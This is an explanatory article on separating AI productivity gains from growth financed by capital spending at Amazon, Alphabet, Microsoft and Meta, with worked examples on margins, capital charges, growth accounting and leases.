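# How to tell AI productivity gains from growth bought with capital spending in company accounts

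## What capital spending, margins and productivity measure

Companies that rent out computing power, or sell software and advertising online, have grown quickly during the artificial intelligence (AI) boom while spending record sums on data centres and chips. A company can grow by getting more out of the resources it already has, which economists call a productivity gain, or by buying more resources. Most growing companies do some of both. Their published accounts do not separate the two, so anyone who wants to know how much AI has added to productivity has to work it out from figures compiled for other purposes.

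Amazon's results for the third quarter of 2026 show how hard it is to tell productivity gains from growth bought with capital spending. Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $28.1 billion on sales of $201.9 billion. Operating income is revenue minus running costs and depreciation, before interest and tax. Amazon's operating margin, which is operating income as a share of revenue, was 13.9%, the highest in its history. But its free cash flow, the cash from operations minus capital spending, was an outflow of $42.4 billion over twelve months, compared with an inflow of $14.8 billion a year earlier. Cash from operations rose 29% to $168.3 billion, while purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, an increase that Amazon attributes primarily to AI.

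Both figures are open to opposite interpretations. The record margin could mean that AI lets Amazon produce more for each dollar of cost, that most of the cost of the new equipment has yet to reach the income statement, or just that cloud computing, which is more profitable than retail, now makes up more of the company's sales. Some of the improvement on the previous year arose because the year-earlier quarter included severance costs (Amazon, 2025). The cash outflow could mean that Amazon is spending more on growth than it will ever earn back, or that it is paying now for machines that will earn money for years, with a large outflow expected at the start. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reported that the shares fell 7% in after-hours trading as investors worried about the cash, while Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told them that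 the opportunity "remains extraordinary".

### A $100 server in three accounts

A single purchase can illustrate how a company can have a healthy margin while more cash goes out than comes in. Suppose a cloud company, which rents out computing over the internet, buys a server for $100 and rents it to customers for $50 a year. Electricity, repairs and technicians cost $12 a year, and sales staff and administration cost another $8. The company chooses to spread the cost of the server over six years, a period called its useful life. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes the finance chief of Alphabet, who gave the same figure for most of its servers and networking equipment. The other numbers are invented, and the example ignores tax and interest.

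The balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a given date. If a company buys a server for $100 in cash, it has $100 less cash and $100 more equipment on the day of the purchase, so its total assets stay the same. The $100 is capital spending, or capex, which is money spent in a period on long-lived assets such as data centres, servers and chips. The server becomes part of the company's capital stock, all the long-lived assets in use at a given time.

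The cash flow statement shows the whole $100 being spent at once. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) places such purchases under investing activities, apart from the cash the business earns by operating.

The income statement subtracts a period's costs from its revenue. The company charges a sixth of the $100, or $16.67, as depreciation in each year of use. Revenue of $50 minus the $12 cost of providing the service leaves a gross profit of $38, a gross margin of 76%. Subtracting $8 of overheads and the $16.67 of depreciation leaves operating income of $13.33, an operating margin of 27%.

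That order follows the SEC's guide. Some companies instead count server depreciation as a direct cost of the service, which gives the same server a gross margin of 43%. The operating margin is 27% either way, so it is the safer figure for comparing companies.

| | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 6 | Six years together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $50 | $50 | $300 |
| Running costs | $20 | $20 | $120 |
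| Depreciation | $16.67 | $16.67 | $100 |
| Operating income | $13.33 | $13.33 | $80 |
| Cash from operations | $30 | $30 | $180 |
| Capital spending | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Free cash flow | −$70 | $30 | $80 |

Cash from operations is $30 a year rather than $13.33 because depreciation isn't a cash payment; the company paid the cash when it bought the server. Over six years, operating income and free cash flow both total $80, so they differ only in timing.

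If the company doubles its purchases each year, buying one server, then two, then four, it has seven servers in the third year. Its revenue is $350, its margin is still 27%, and it has a free cash outflow of $190. The outflow doesn't mean anything has gone wrong, but productivity hasn't risen, because every server does exactly what the first one did.

If customers stop renting the server after four years, it will have brought in $120 of cash for an outlay of $100, a surplus of $20 instead of the expected $80. The first year's accounts will still be the same as if they had rented it for all six years, because the six-year life is an estimate that the company had no reason to revise that early.

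Net income, the profit left after interest, tax and everything else, is a poor substitute for operating income here. Amazon and Alphabet own stakes in other companies, and net income includes changes in the value of those stakes, which have nothing to do with how well Amazon and Alphabet run their data centres. In its second-quarter release, Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6 billion, which included $53.4 billion of pre-tax, non-operating income, mainly from its investments in the AI developer Anthropic. In Alphabet's third quarter, operating income rose 30% while net income fell 24%, largely because gains on investments had turned into losses, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

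Free cash flow also needs care, because US accounting rules do not define it. SEC staff describe the usual formula as operating cash flow less capital spending, but warn that the measure "does not have a uniform definition" (reprinted in Deloitte's *4.11 Presentation of Free Cash Flow*). The National Law Review's *Free Cash Flow Under the Microscope* (2026) covers 238 cash flow measures from 205 large American companies. More than half make a single adjustment to operating cash flow, usually for capital spending, but companies differ on whether to include items such as leases and software in that adjustment.

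### What the income statement leaves out

Operating income does not subtract the return that investors require on their capital. If they require 10% a year on a $100 server, the capital charge is $10 in the first year. Economic profit is operating income minus the capital charge, so if the server adds $13.33 to operating income that year, it adds $3.33 to economic profit. A related measure, the return on added capital, is the rise in yearly operating income divided by the capital added to produce it. Here it is $13.33 divided by $100, or about 13%.

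Capital intensity is capital per dollar of revenue, but analysts use the term for both the stock of capital and yearly capital spending. In year 1 the server's capital intensity is $2 on either basis. In year 2 the company spends nothing, so capital intensity on the spending basis drops to zero, although the same server is still running.

A price change can also move a margin by changing the markup, which is the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit. If computing is scarce and the company raises the server's rent from $50 to $55, its operating margin rises from 27% to 33%, even though customers get no more computing.

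### Productivity in a bakery

Economists who measure productivity try to strip out such price changes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the country's official figures, compares quantities of goods and services with quantities of inputs. Its *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook defines labour productivity as output per hour worked, and total factor productivity as output per unit of all inputs combined, including labour, purchased inputs and capital.

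Suppose a bakery's only baker makes 100 loaves a day. The owner installs a 10% larger oven, and the baker makes 105 loaves in the same hours, so labour productivity rises 5%. Part of that gain comes from capital deepening, an increase in capital per worker, which raises output per worker even if technology stands still. The Bureau weights the growth of each input by its share of costs. If the oven makes up 30% of the bakery's costs and the baker the other 70%, ignoring flour, the larger oven adds 3% to output (30% of 10%), or three of the five extra loaves. The other two are a gain in total factor productivity, perhaps because the baker found a better order in which to bake things. With the old oven, that change alone would have raised output to about 102 loaves, with no capital deepening.

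A cloud company that fills new data centres without hiring many people is like the bakery with the bigger oven, on a vast scale. Its output per hour of work can rise sharply, but the rise alone doesn't show how much of it came from capital spending.

The two leftover loaves are a remainder, whatever the extra input fails to explain. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity Release Technical Notes*, total factor productivity reflects the joint influence of new technology, efficiency improvements, returns to scale, the reallocation of resources and other factors. A cloud company might therefore post a real gain in it because huge data centres are cheaper to run per server than small ones, with AI contributing nothing. (The same notes use "capital intensity" for capital input per hour worked, which is a different ratio from the one that analysts take from company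 accounts.)

Capital is also the hardest input to price. The baker draws a wage, but the owner gets no bill for using an oven they already own, so the Bureau has to calculate what that bill would be. In the simplest version, it multiplies the asset's price by the sum of the depreciation rate and a suitable rate of return. For the $100 server with a 10% return, the first-year cost is $26.67, of which only the $16.67 of depreciation appears in the income statement.

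### Gains for the seller and gains for the buyer

AI can raise productivity at the company that sells it or at the companies that buy it, and people often conflate the two when they argue about whether AI is "paying off".

The seller becomes more productive when it gets more useful output from the same staff, chips and electricity. In remarks that Fitzgerald quotes, Meta told investors that Muse, an AI system it launched in the third quarter, is "very compute-intensive to run", and that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If Meta does so by serving the same users with a tenth of the computing, that will be a productivity gain inside the company.

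The buyer's gain is much harder to see from the seller's accounts. For example, an insurer might pay a cloud company $1 million a year for AI that drafts letters to claimants. If the AI saves $3 million of staff time, the cloud company records $1 million of revenue, and the other $2 million stays with the insurer or goes to policyholders as lower premiums. The cloud company records the same revenue if the AI saves nothing, at least until the insurer cancels. Buyers presumably expect to gain at least what they pay, but many are experimenting in a technology's early years, and their expectations can be wrong.

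A buyer's gain can even reduce the seller's revenue from a given job. Amazon advertises that Strands harness, software that guides an AI model through multi-step tasks, cuts the cost of a task by 32% compared with rival software. It does this by using fewer tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies meter usage, so when a customer switches, the model's supplier has fewer tokens to bill for the same work. Amazon also reports that token volume on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, grew nearly seventeenfold in a year. That is good evidence that people are using the service much more, but it doesn't show what they produced with it.

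Amazon is, in a sense, a buyer as well as a seller of computing, because its shops run on its own machines. The *Segment Information* note in its filings describes how Amazon divides its technology infrastructure among its businesses by usage, with most going to the cloud business. If AI on those machines made the warehouses run better, the benefit would appear in the retail business's profits.

### The four largest spenders

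Amazon sells goods, delivery and advertising, and rents out computing through Amazon Web Services (AWS). In the third quarter of 2026, AWS had sales of $46.0 billion, 23% of the company's total, and operating income of $17.8 billion, 63% of the total. AI can affect Amazon's profits through the computing and models it rents to others, and through lower operating costs in its own warehouses and offices.

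Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned $82.0 billion of its $127.6 billion in revenue that quarter from advertising (凤凰网, 2026, *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报*). Revenue at Google Cloud, which rents out computing, more than doubled to $30.7 billion. Xinhua reports that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credits AI investment with the fastest growth in search queries in five years. But growth in search revenue slowed to 12% from 17% the quarter before, and some investors fear that AI is weakening the search business (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

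Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, rose 48%. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeds supply. When demand exceeds supply, Azure's growth depends heavily on how fast Microsoft can add capacity, so rapid growth is weak evidence of productivity.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earns its money mainly from advertising. AI affects its profits mostly by choosing which posts and adverts people see, and the company hopes to earn revenue from Muse later. Meta (2026) reported that revenue rose 26% to $64.6 billion, while its operating margin fell to 20% from 40% a year earlier. In the same release, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that "our investments are paying off". Jassy made much the same claim for AWS in a quarter when Amazon's margin reached a record high.

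In October 2026, the four companies expected combined capital spending of $720–740 billion for that calendar year, by Fitzgerald's tally: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Not all of it is for AI. D'Innocenzio notes that Amazon's figure also covers robots and satellites.

Little of this spending reaches the income statement quickly. About 65% of Alphabet's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, and the rest went to data centres with useful lives of seven to forty years. If Alphabet spreads the cost evenly over the assets' useful lives, between $12 and $16 of every $100 spent will reduce operating income in the first full year of use.

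## A basic test that counts the cost of capital

Any test of whether a company has become more productive has to count the capital charge as well as wages, electricity and depreciation. Operating income leaves out the capital charge.

The method comes from Robert Solow's *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957), which split the growth of American output per hour into a part that came from extra capital and a remainder. Economists call this growth accounting. It also works for a single company if the figures are available.

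### Growth accounting for one company

For a company, the sum looks like this:

> productivity growth = output growth − (labour's share of cost × growth of labour + purchased inputs' share × growth of purchased inputs + capital's share × growth of capital)

Purchased inputs include electricity and repairs. The three shares add up to one. "Productivity" means total factor productivity, as in the earlier example of the baker with the bigger oven.

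A hypothetical cloud company has revenue of $100 million and running costs of $60 million, which cover labour and purchased inputs. It also uses $60 million of equipment, new at the start of the year, which it depreciates over six years at $10 million a year. Its investors require a 10% return, so the capital charge is $6 million. Total cost is $76 million, of which running costs make up 79% and capital (depreciation plus the charge) 21%. If the company uses 5% more labour and purchased inputs and 20% more equipment over a year, its total inputs, weighted by these shares, grow by about 8%. If output grows 10%, productivity rises about 2%.

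That 2% is output the company didn't pay for. *The Explanation of Productivity Change* (Jorgenson and Griliches, 1967) calls such improvements "costless", a term taken from an earlier economist. If a company doubles its output by buying chips that are twice as fast at twice the price, it has paid for the whole improvement, and its productivity hasn't changed.

The same paper shows that subtracting the growth of the output price from the growth of input prices gives the same figure for productivity growth. Suppose a company that just breaks even pays 5% more for everything it buys and charges 3% more for what it sells. If it still breaks even, it must be getting about 2% more output from each unit of input.

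This works because Jorgenson and Griliches start from an identity in which the value of a company's output equals the value of all its inputs, with no economic profit left over. The cloud company, however, has $24 million left over. For a company like that, it is safer to use the cost of making one unit instead of the selling price. Productivity growth then equals the growth of input prices minus the growth of unit cost. If input prices don't change, a fall in unit cost is the productivity gain.

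Both forms need three strong assumptions. Doubling every input has to double output, which economists call constant returns to scale. Companies have to choose their inputs so that the last dollar spent on chips adds as much output as the last dollar spent on engineers. And the analyst has to split every payment correctly into a price and a quantity. Cloud companies fit these assumptions poorly, because large ones run more cheaply than small ones, they can't resize a data centre at will, and outsiders rarely know what they paid per chip.

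Jorgenson and Griliches tested how much measurement errors matter by applying the method to the American private economy from 1945 to 1965. At first, the growth of inputs explained 52.4% of the growth of output, leaving productivity growth of 1.60% a year. After they corrected the prices of investment goods, the hours that people and machines worked, and the way they added up different kinds of capital, inputs explained 82.7% and productivity growth fell to 0.58% a year. The correction for machine hours is less solid than others because they had data only on electric motors in factories and assumed that all other capital followed the same trend, which they admit is "a very strong assumption". Still, the error goes in the same direction in company accounts, where any input growth that an analyst overlooks is counted as productivity growth.

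### What investors require

As with the bakery's oven, the company gets no bill for using its equipment, so the capital charge has to be estimated from what investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to make such an estimate when it investigated whether the big cloud providers were earning too much. The CMA's *Appendix E* starts with the return that shareholders expect after inflation, which it estimates at 6.2% to 8.1% for these businesses, and adds inflation of 2.0% to 2.7%. It then scales the result up for tax at 15% to 20%, to make it comparable with operating income, which is a pre-tax figure. This gives roughly 10% to 14% a year. Amazon objected to the use of averages across companies, but company-specific figures with newer data gave a similar range for Amazon Web Services (AWS), 9.7% to 14.6%.

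So the 10% in the example is at the low end, and it may be too low for AI. The CMA's range describes the cloud business over roughly the past decade, and a data center full of AI chips could well be riskier to own.

Because operating margin leaves out the charge for capital, it can fall when a company rents equipment instead of owning it. Suppose the cloud company sells its equipment and rents identical machines for $16 million a year, which covers the new owner's depreciation and required return. Running costs rise to $76 million and depreciation disappears. The operating margin drops from 30% to 24%, although the same staff run identical machines for the same customers. Economic profit is 24% of revenue before and after. When the CMA can calculate a return on capital, it doesn't normally accept margins alone as a test of whether profits exceed the normal level.

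### Three ways to double revenue

Suppose the company doubles its revenue to $200 million, while its selling prices and the prices it pays stay the same. Revenue can then serve as a measure of output. The table shows three ways the company could have achieved this growth.

| $ million, unless marked | Start | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Running costs | 60 | 120 | 96 | 100 |
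| Capital | 60 | 120 | 240 | 120 |
| Depreciation | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Capital charge at 10% | 6 | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| Total cost | 76 | 152 | 160 | 132 |
| Operating income | 30 | 60 | 64 | 80 |
| Operating margin | 30% | 30% | 32% | 40% |
| Economic profit | 24 | 48 | 40 | 68 |
| Economic profit, share of revenue | 24% | 24% | 20% | 34% |
| Total cost per dollar of revenue | $0.76 | $0.76 | $0.80 | $0.66 |

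In Case A, everything doubles, including operating income, so the margin holds at 30%. Each dollar of revenue still costs 76 cents to produce. A steady margin during fast growth can be an achievement, but it is not evidence of a productivity gain when the capital stock has grown as fast as revenue.

Case B misleads people. The company has bought expensive equipment that needs fewer technicians and less electricity, so running costs fall from 60 cents per dollar of revenue to 48, and the operating margin rises to 32%. But capital per dollar of revenue has doubled from 60 cents to $1.20. With the capital charge included, a dollar of revenue now costs 80 cents to produce, and productivity has fallen by 5%.

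Case B counts as a gain only if investors require a return of less than 3.3% on capital, which is far below the CMA's range. Relying on the operating margin amounts to setting the required return at zero, so it gives the right answer only if investors would accept a very low return.

As a quick rule, for each extra dollar of capital per dollar of revenue, the operating margin has to rise by the required return to cover the cost of that capital. In Case B, the company added 60 cents of capital per dollar of revenue, so at a required return of 10% its margin needed to rise by six percentage points, but it rose by only two.

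Case B was still good for shareholders. Economic profit rose from $24 million to $40 million, because the extra $100 million of revenue brought only $84 million of extra cost. A company can invest sensibly and earn more than its investors require while using more resources per unit of output than before.

In Case C, capital doubles along with revenue but running costs rise only to $100 million. Unit cost falls to 66 cents, and 76 divided by 66 gives a productivity gain of about 15%. The quantity form agrees. Running inputs grew by 67% and capital by 100%, which with the starting weights makes 74% for inputs as a whole, and 2.00 divided by 1.74 is again 1.15. (With changes this large one has to divide. Subtracting 74% from 100% would give 26%, which is far too much.)

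All this depends on constant prices. A price rise makes unit cost look better than it is, just as it did with the server's margin. If a company passes its gains on to customers through lower prices, its unit cost will look worse than it is.

AWS is a real case that falls between B and C. By the CMA's figures, its operating margin rose from 30% in 2020 to 37% in 2024, while its operating income as a share of total assets fell from 28% to 26%. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives the assets behind each dollar of revenue, which rose from about $1.07 to $1.42. A 10% capital charge on the additional 35 cents offsets 3.5 of the seven points of margin gained, and a 14% charge offsets nearly five. Some improvement remains at either rate, but it is much smaller than the seven-point rise, and price changes or longer useful lives could account for part of it.

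The newest figures do worse under the rule. AWS's margin was 38.7% in the third quarter of 2026, less than two points above its 2024 level. At a required return of 10%, an increase of 17 cents in assets per dollar of revenue would cancel out that gain. Given what Amazon has spent since 2024, the actual increase is very likely larger.

### The stock in use, not the year's spending

The capital in the formula is the stock that the company uses. A common mistake is to use yearly capital spending instead, which can badly distort the result. For example, once the cloud company's equipment is of mixed ages, it has to replace about $10 million of it every year. To reach Case A within a year, it must buy those replacements plus $60 million of additional equipment, or $70 million in all.

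Suppose a company always uses 60 cents of equipment for each dollar of revenue. In a year when its revenue doubles, its capital spending rises sevenfold, which looks like a collapse in productivity. The next year, its revenue stays the same and it spends $20 million on replacing equipment. Its capital spending has fallen by 71%, which looks like a huge productivity gain.

Jorgenson and Griliches use the standard relationship that capital spending equals the change in the capital stock plus replacement. The stock's growth rate is therefore spending divided by the existing stock, minus the share of that stock that needs replacing. For Case A, that is 117% minus 17%, or 100%. The calculation doesn't use last year's spending.

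Amazon's purchases of property and equipment were about 82% higher in the twelve months to September 2026 than in the twelve months before, but that increase doesn't measure how fast its capital stock grew. A company's capital stock can also keep growing after its spending levels off. If the cloud company in Case A kept spending $70 million a year, its spending growth would be zero, but its capital stock would rise by $50 million, or 42%, in the following year.

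A half-built data centre can't produce revenue, so the test should exclude it from the capital in use, although investors still want a return on the money spent on it. The annual cost of a dollar of capital also depends on how long the asset lasts. With a 10% required return, a dollar of servers with a six-year life costs about 27 cents a year, while a dollar of buildings with a thirty-year life costs about 13 cents. A company that shifts its spending from buildings to servers therefore uses more capital each year, even if the total on its balance sheet doesn't change.

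Jorgenson and Griliches call the failure to make this distinction an "almost universal conceptual error", and correcting this error alone raised the share of growth that inputs explained from 71.6% to 82.7%. Their yearly price for capital also subtracts any rise in the asset's value, or adds any fall. The example makes no separate adjustment for chips losing value because straight-line depreciation already allows for it. That allowance is only as accurate as the useful life the company chooses.

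### Bigger companies and fuller machines

The numbers in Case C could reflect a better way of working, but they could equally come from spreading fixed costs over a larger business. Suppose that $20 million of the original $60 million in running costs went on things the company needs only once, such as writing its software and running its head office. When the business doubles, those costs stay at $20 million and the other $40 million becomes $80 million. Running costs then total $100 million, exactly as in Case C.

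Economies of scale of this kind are common enough to worry about. The CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025) concludes that larger cloud providers have lower average costs than smaller ones. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, argues that AI may strengthen this effect, because a model is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, but doesn't measure it. *Productivity Measurement, R&D Assets and Mark-ups in OECD Countries* divides the measured productivity growth of whole economies into a scale effect and a remainder, and finds that each explains about half. That split need not hold at Amazon or Microsoft, but it would be rash to assume that scale explains none of their productivity growth.

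Companies seldom publish which of their costs are fixed, but it helps to look at where the saving occurred. If administration and product development costs barely grew while electricity use and the number of technicians per server stayed the same, scale is the more likely explanation. A fall in the electricity or labour needed for each unit of computing suggests better methods or better machines.

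Filling idle capacity can also look like a productivity gain, but the effect is temporary. Suppose the cloud company doubles its equipment in year two, but the new customers don't arrive until year three. In year two, revenue is still $100 million and running costs are still $60 million, but depreciation is now $20 million and the capital charge $12 million. Unit cost rises from 76 cents to 92, and the operating margin falls to 20%. In year three, revenue doubles and the company is in Case A, with a unit cost of 76 cents and a margin of 30%. Comparing years two and three shows ten points of extra margin and a productivity gain of 21%, although neither measure has improved since year one.

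Hall (1986) found that in many American industries the typical firm operates where average cost is still falling as output rises, so this isn't unique to data centres. Standard productivity measures handle it poorly because, as *Productivity Measurement with Nonstatic Expectations and Varying Capacity Utilization* points out, they assume that a company can adjust all its inputs instantly. A company with a half-empty data centre can't immediately shed the unused half. In *Productivity Measurement Using Capital Asset Valuation to Adjust for Variations in Utilization*, Berndt and Fuss attribute about 50% of the measured decline in productivity growth in US manufacturing from 1973 to 1977 to factories running further below capacity. They leave the quantity of capital unchanged and lower the value of its services when demand is weak, using companies' stock market valuations as a guide.

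A simpler way to attempt the same correction is to weight capital by what it earned instead of by what investors required. Idle equipment earns less, so it automatically counts for less. According to Zegeye and Rosenblum (2000), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics does this in its official figures, but economies of scale and markups complicate the method.

Markups distort the result when everything left after running costs is counted as capital's earnings. In the example, the cloud company had $40 million left at the start, but the required cost of its capital was only $16 million. Using the $40 million raises capital's weight from 21% to 40%. The gain in Case C then shrinks from 15% to 11%, and the loss in Case B grows from 5% to 22%, purely because the company charges well above its costs. For very profitable companies, the required return is the better choice, with a separate check on how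 fully the machines are used.

Data centres seem to be fairly full at present. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes high utilisation in existing ones, and Microsoft still has more demand than it can serve. If so, these companies can't expect much more improvement from filling empty machines, and a drop in demand would quickly raise their unit costs.

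### The order of checks

The order matters because an error in the capital stock spoils every later calculation.

1. Measure the growth of the capital stock in use, and set it against the growth of revenue over the same period. If the two match and the margin hasn't moved, this is Case A, and there is no gain to explain unless selling prices or input prices have changed.
2. Check that depreciation is believable before using the operating margin, especially if the company has recently changed its useful lives.
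3. Subtract a capital charge, once at 10% and once at 14%. If economic profit as a share of revenue rises at one rate and falls at the other, the accounts don't settle the matter.
4. Compare the rise in operating income with the capital added. This is a test of whether the investment was worthwhile, which, as in Case B, it can be without any gain in productivity.
5. Find out who is paying for the new revenue, and whether they are likely to keep paying, since a drop in demand would leave the new machines idle.
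6. Only then look for the cause of any remaining fall in unit cost. Prices come first, then how full the machines were in each period, then scale. AI is a candidate for whatever is left.

An outsider can do most of this test for AWS, because Amazon publishes the unit's assets as well as its profits. Microsoft doesn't prepare a separate balance sheet for Azure in the ordinary course of business, so the CMA had to build one from estimates. None of the large cloud providers formally separates AI from the rest of its cloud revenue and profit, as Carpinelli and colleagues note, so outsiders can't test anything smaller than the whole cloud business.

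## Measuring how much capital a company uses

To compare the growth of capital with the growth of revenue, an analyst needs a capital figure measured the same way at every company. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each report capital spending, but they treat leased equipment in three different ways, and none of the four figures covers all the capital the company uses.

### From the headline figure to a comparable one

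The starting point is the cash a company paid for property and equipment, which is listed in its cash flow statement. Alphabet uses this number as its headline figure, and *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) gives it as $51.4 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Amazon first subtracts what it received from equipment sales and incentives, and *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) gives the resulting figure as $75.9 billion for the quarter.

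Amazon's own releases provide a check on that figure. Its net purchases were $210.7 billion in the year to September 2026 and $169.0 billion in the year to June. The two periods share three quarters, so the $41.7 billion difference is the increase from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025) puts the 2025 quarter at $34.2 billion, which makes the 2026 quarter $75.9 billion.

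The measure should also include finance leases. A finance lease is close to a purchase on credit. It may, for example, run for most of the equipment's life. The equipment goes on the balance sheet as if the company had bought it, but the cash flow statement shows no purchase. Microsoft includes the full value of the equipment in its capital spending figure when the lease begins, Meta includes only the part of each lease payment that repays the debt, and Alphabet and Amazon include neither.

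Leaving out finance leases understates capital intensity and overstates its growth when a company switches from leasing to buying. At Microsoft, for example, cash purchases grew faster than total capital spending, partly because finance leases made up a smaller share, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). The gap is small at Amazon, where Fitzgerald's figure including finance leases is $78.7 billion, about 4% more than the net cash figure.

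Operating leases typically cover only part of an asset's life, and the company returns the asset afterwards. The balance sheet shows the present value of the remaining payments, usually on a separate line from property and equipment. None of the four companies counts operating leases in its headline figure, so a company that leases its buildings this way looks less capital-intensive than one that owns them.

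An analyst measuring the capital in use has to subtract assets under construction, or capital intensity will be too high. All four headline figures include money spent on unfinished data centres, and so does property on the balance sheet.

The last item is computing capacity rented from other firms. The fee is a running cost and the servers are on the supplier's balance sheet, so the headline figure excludes them and makes capital intensity look too low, unless the contract counts as a finance lease. S&P Global (2026) reports that Alphabet expected modest pressure on its third-quarter margin because it was adding more expensive third-party capacity to its own data centres. Meta also rents capacity, and Amazon lists it among the customers that signed new AWS agreements in the quarter.

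Chips that a company intends to sell don't belong in any of this. Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026, and Alphabet has linked the build-up to sales of TPU systems, which contain its own AI chips. A chip that Alphabet installs in its own data centre is part of its capital stock, while an identical chip awaiting a buyer is inventory. (Inventory still ties up investors' money, so it belongs in the capital charge.)

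### The same server bought, leased and rented

The earlier $100 server brings in $50 a year, costs $20 a year to run and lasts six years. If a leasing firm bought it instead and wanted a 10% return, the firm would have to charge $22.96 at the end of each year for six years.

The table compares four ways to get the use of that server. The operating lease lasts only three years, at the same yearly rent. In the last column, another firm also runs the server and adds the $12 cost of electricity, repairs and technicians to its fee.

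| First year | Bought | Finance lease | Operating lease | Rented capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Rent or fee in running costs | $0 | $0 | $22.96 | $34.96 |
| Other running costs | $20 | $20 | $20 | $8 |
| Depreciation | $16.67 | $16.67 | $0 | $0 |
| Operating income | $13.33 | $13.33 | $7.04 | $7.04 |
| Operating margin | 27% | 27% | 14% | 14% |
| Asset on the balance sheet at the start | $100 | $100 | $57 | $0 |
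| That asset per dollar of revenue | $2.00 | $2.00 | $1.14 | $0 |

With the finance lease, first-year capital spending is $100 by Microsoft's definition, $13 by Meta's and zero by Alphabet's or Amazon's. The server is the same, and so is the operating margin, because the first year's $10 of interest is deducted after operating income is calculated.

The margin halves under the operating lease and the rental because the rent includes the owner's return on capital. Capital intensity also appears to fall, although the company is using the same machine. The third-party capacity that Alphabet rents costs more than its own, so part of the drop in Alphabet's margin is real.

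The same calculation can be reversed to estimate capital from rent. If $22.96 of yearly rent pays for a $100 server, each dollar of rent represents about $4.36 of capital. For rented capacity, the analyst must first subtract electricity and staff, which are about a third of the fee here. A company that paid $1 billion a year on these terms would be using roughly $2.9 billion of servers. For buildings, each dollar of rent represents much more capital, about nine dollars over thirty years, so the estimate depends on what the contract covers. These estimates are rough, but they are better than counting rented capacity as zero.

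### Capital spending as a share of revenue

The table below uses each company's own definition, so comparing figures within a row is safer than comparing companies. All figures are for the quarter that ended in September.

| | Capital spending, 2025 | Share of revenue | Capital spending, 2026 | Share of revenue | Revenue growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $34.2bn | 19% | $75.9bn | 38% | 12% |
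| Alphabet | $24.0bn | 23% | $51.4bn | 40% | 25% |
| Microsoft | $34.9bn | 45% | $45.2bn | 49% | 19% |
| Meta | $19.4bn | 38% | $34.9bn | 54% | 26% |

With finance leases included, Amazon's share rises from 20% to 39%. Alphabet's 2025 share uses the revenue of $102.35 billion reported in AP's *Alphabet* (2025). Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) gives Meta's revenue for both years and its 2026 spending. Meta's 2025 spending is calculated from the 80% growth that Fitzgerald reports.

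Microsoft's revenue was $77.7 billion in the 2025 quarter (Microsoft, 2025) and $92.3 billion a year later (Microsoft, *FY27 Q1*). Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure sees 40% revenue growth in Q1* gives capital spending for the earlier quarter, and Bishop's *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (2026) gives it for the later one.

Microsoft's share rose by only four points, but the mix of its spending changed a lot. 财联社 reports that about half went on short-lived assets such as processors in the 2025 quarter, and about 75% in the 2026 quarter. This implies that spending on short-lived assets nearly doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion, while spending on everything else fell by about a third. 陆 (2026) reports in *微软最新财报出炉* that the short-lived assets include more expensive memory and storage, so some of the increase bought no extra computing.

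Timing can also distort a single quarter's figures. Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion of capital spending, which would have put its share at 54% or more. Amazon's Prime Day sale fell mostly in the second quarter in 2026 but entirely in the third in 2025, and adjusting for that would move its share by about a percentage point. Adding up four quarters removes most of these distortions.

Even so, the rise is too large to be explained by timing alone. Together the four companies put 43% of their revenue into capital spending in the 2026 quarter, up from 28% a year earlier. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) reports that the share for twenty large cloud and internet companies rose from under 9% in 2021 to over 16% in the first half of 2025. Synergy called that level comfortable because telecoms companies typically spend 16–18%. The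 four companies now spend far more than that, so the argument no longer applies to them.

Amazon's capital spending as a share of revenue averages two very different businesses, and Fitzgerald's figures for the cloud business, AWS, are inconsistent. He puts AWS capital spending at $51.1 billion and describes it as over 73% of Amazon's total. But it is 65% of the $78.7 billion he gives for the whole company, and 73% would be about $57 billion. Amazon has said only that the majority of its spending is for AWS, which is consistent with either figure. Until someone settles the question using the segment figures in Amazon's filing, it is sensible to use the range. On that basis, AWS's capital spending was between 111% and 125% of its $46.0 billion of revenue, and the rest of Amazon spent between 14% and 18% of its revenue.

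### From yearly spending to the capital stock

The productivity test requires a measure of the capital stock, which none of these shares provides. The nearest published figure is net property and equipment, which is what the company paid for these assets minus depreciation so far. Dividing a year's revenue by this figure gives revenue per dollar of property and equipment. If that ratio falls, the capital stock is growing faster than revenue.

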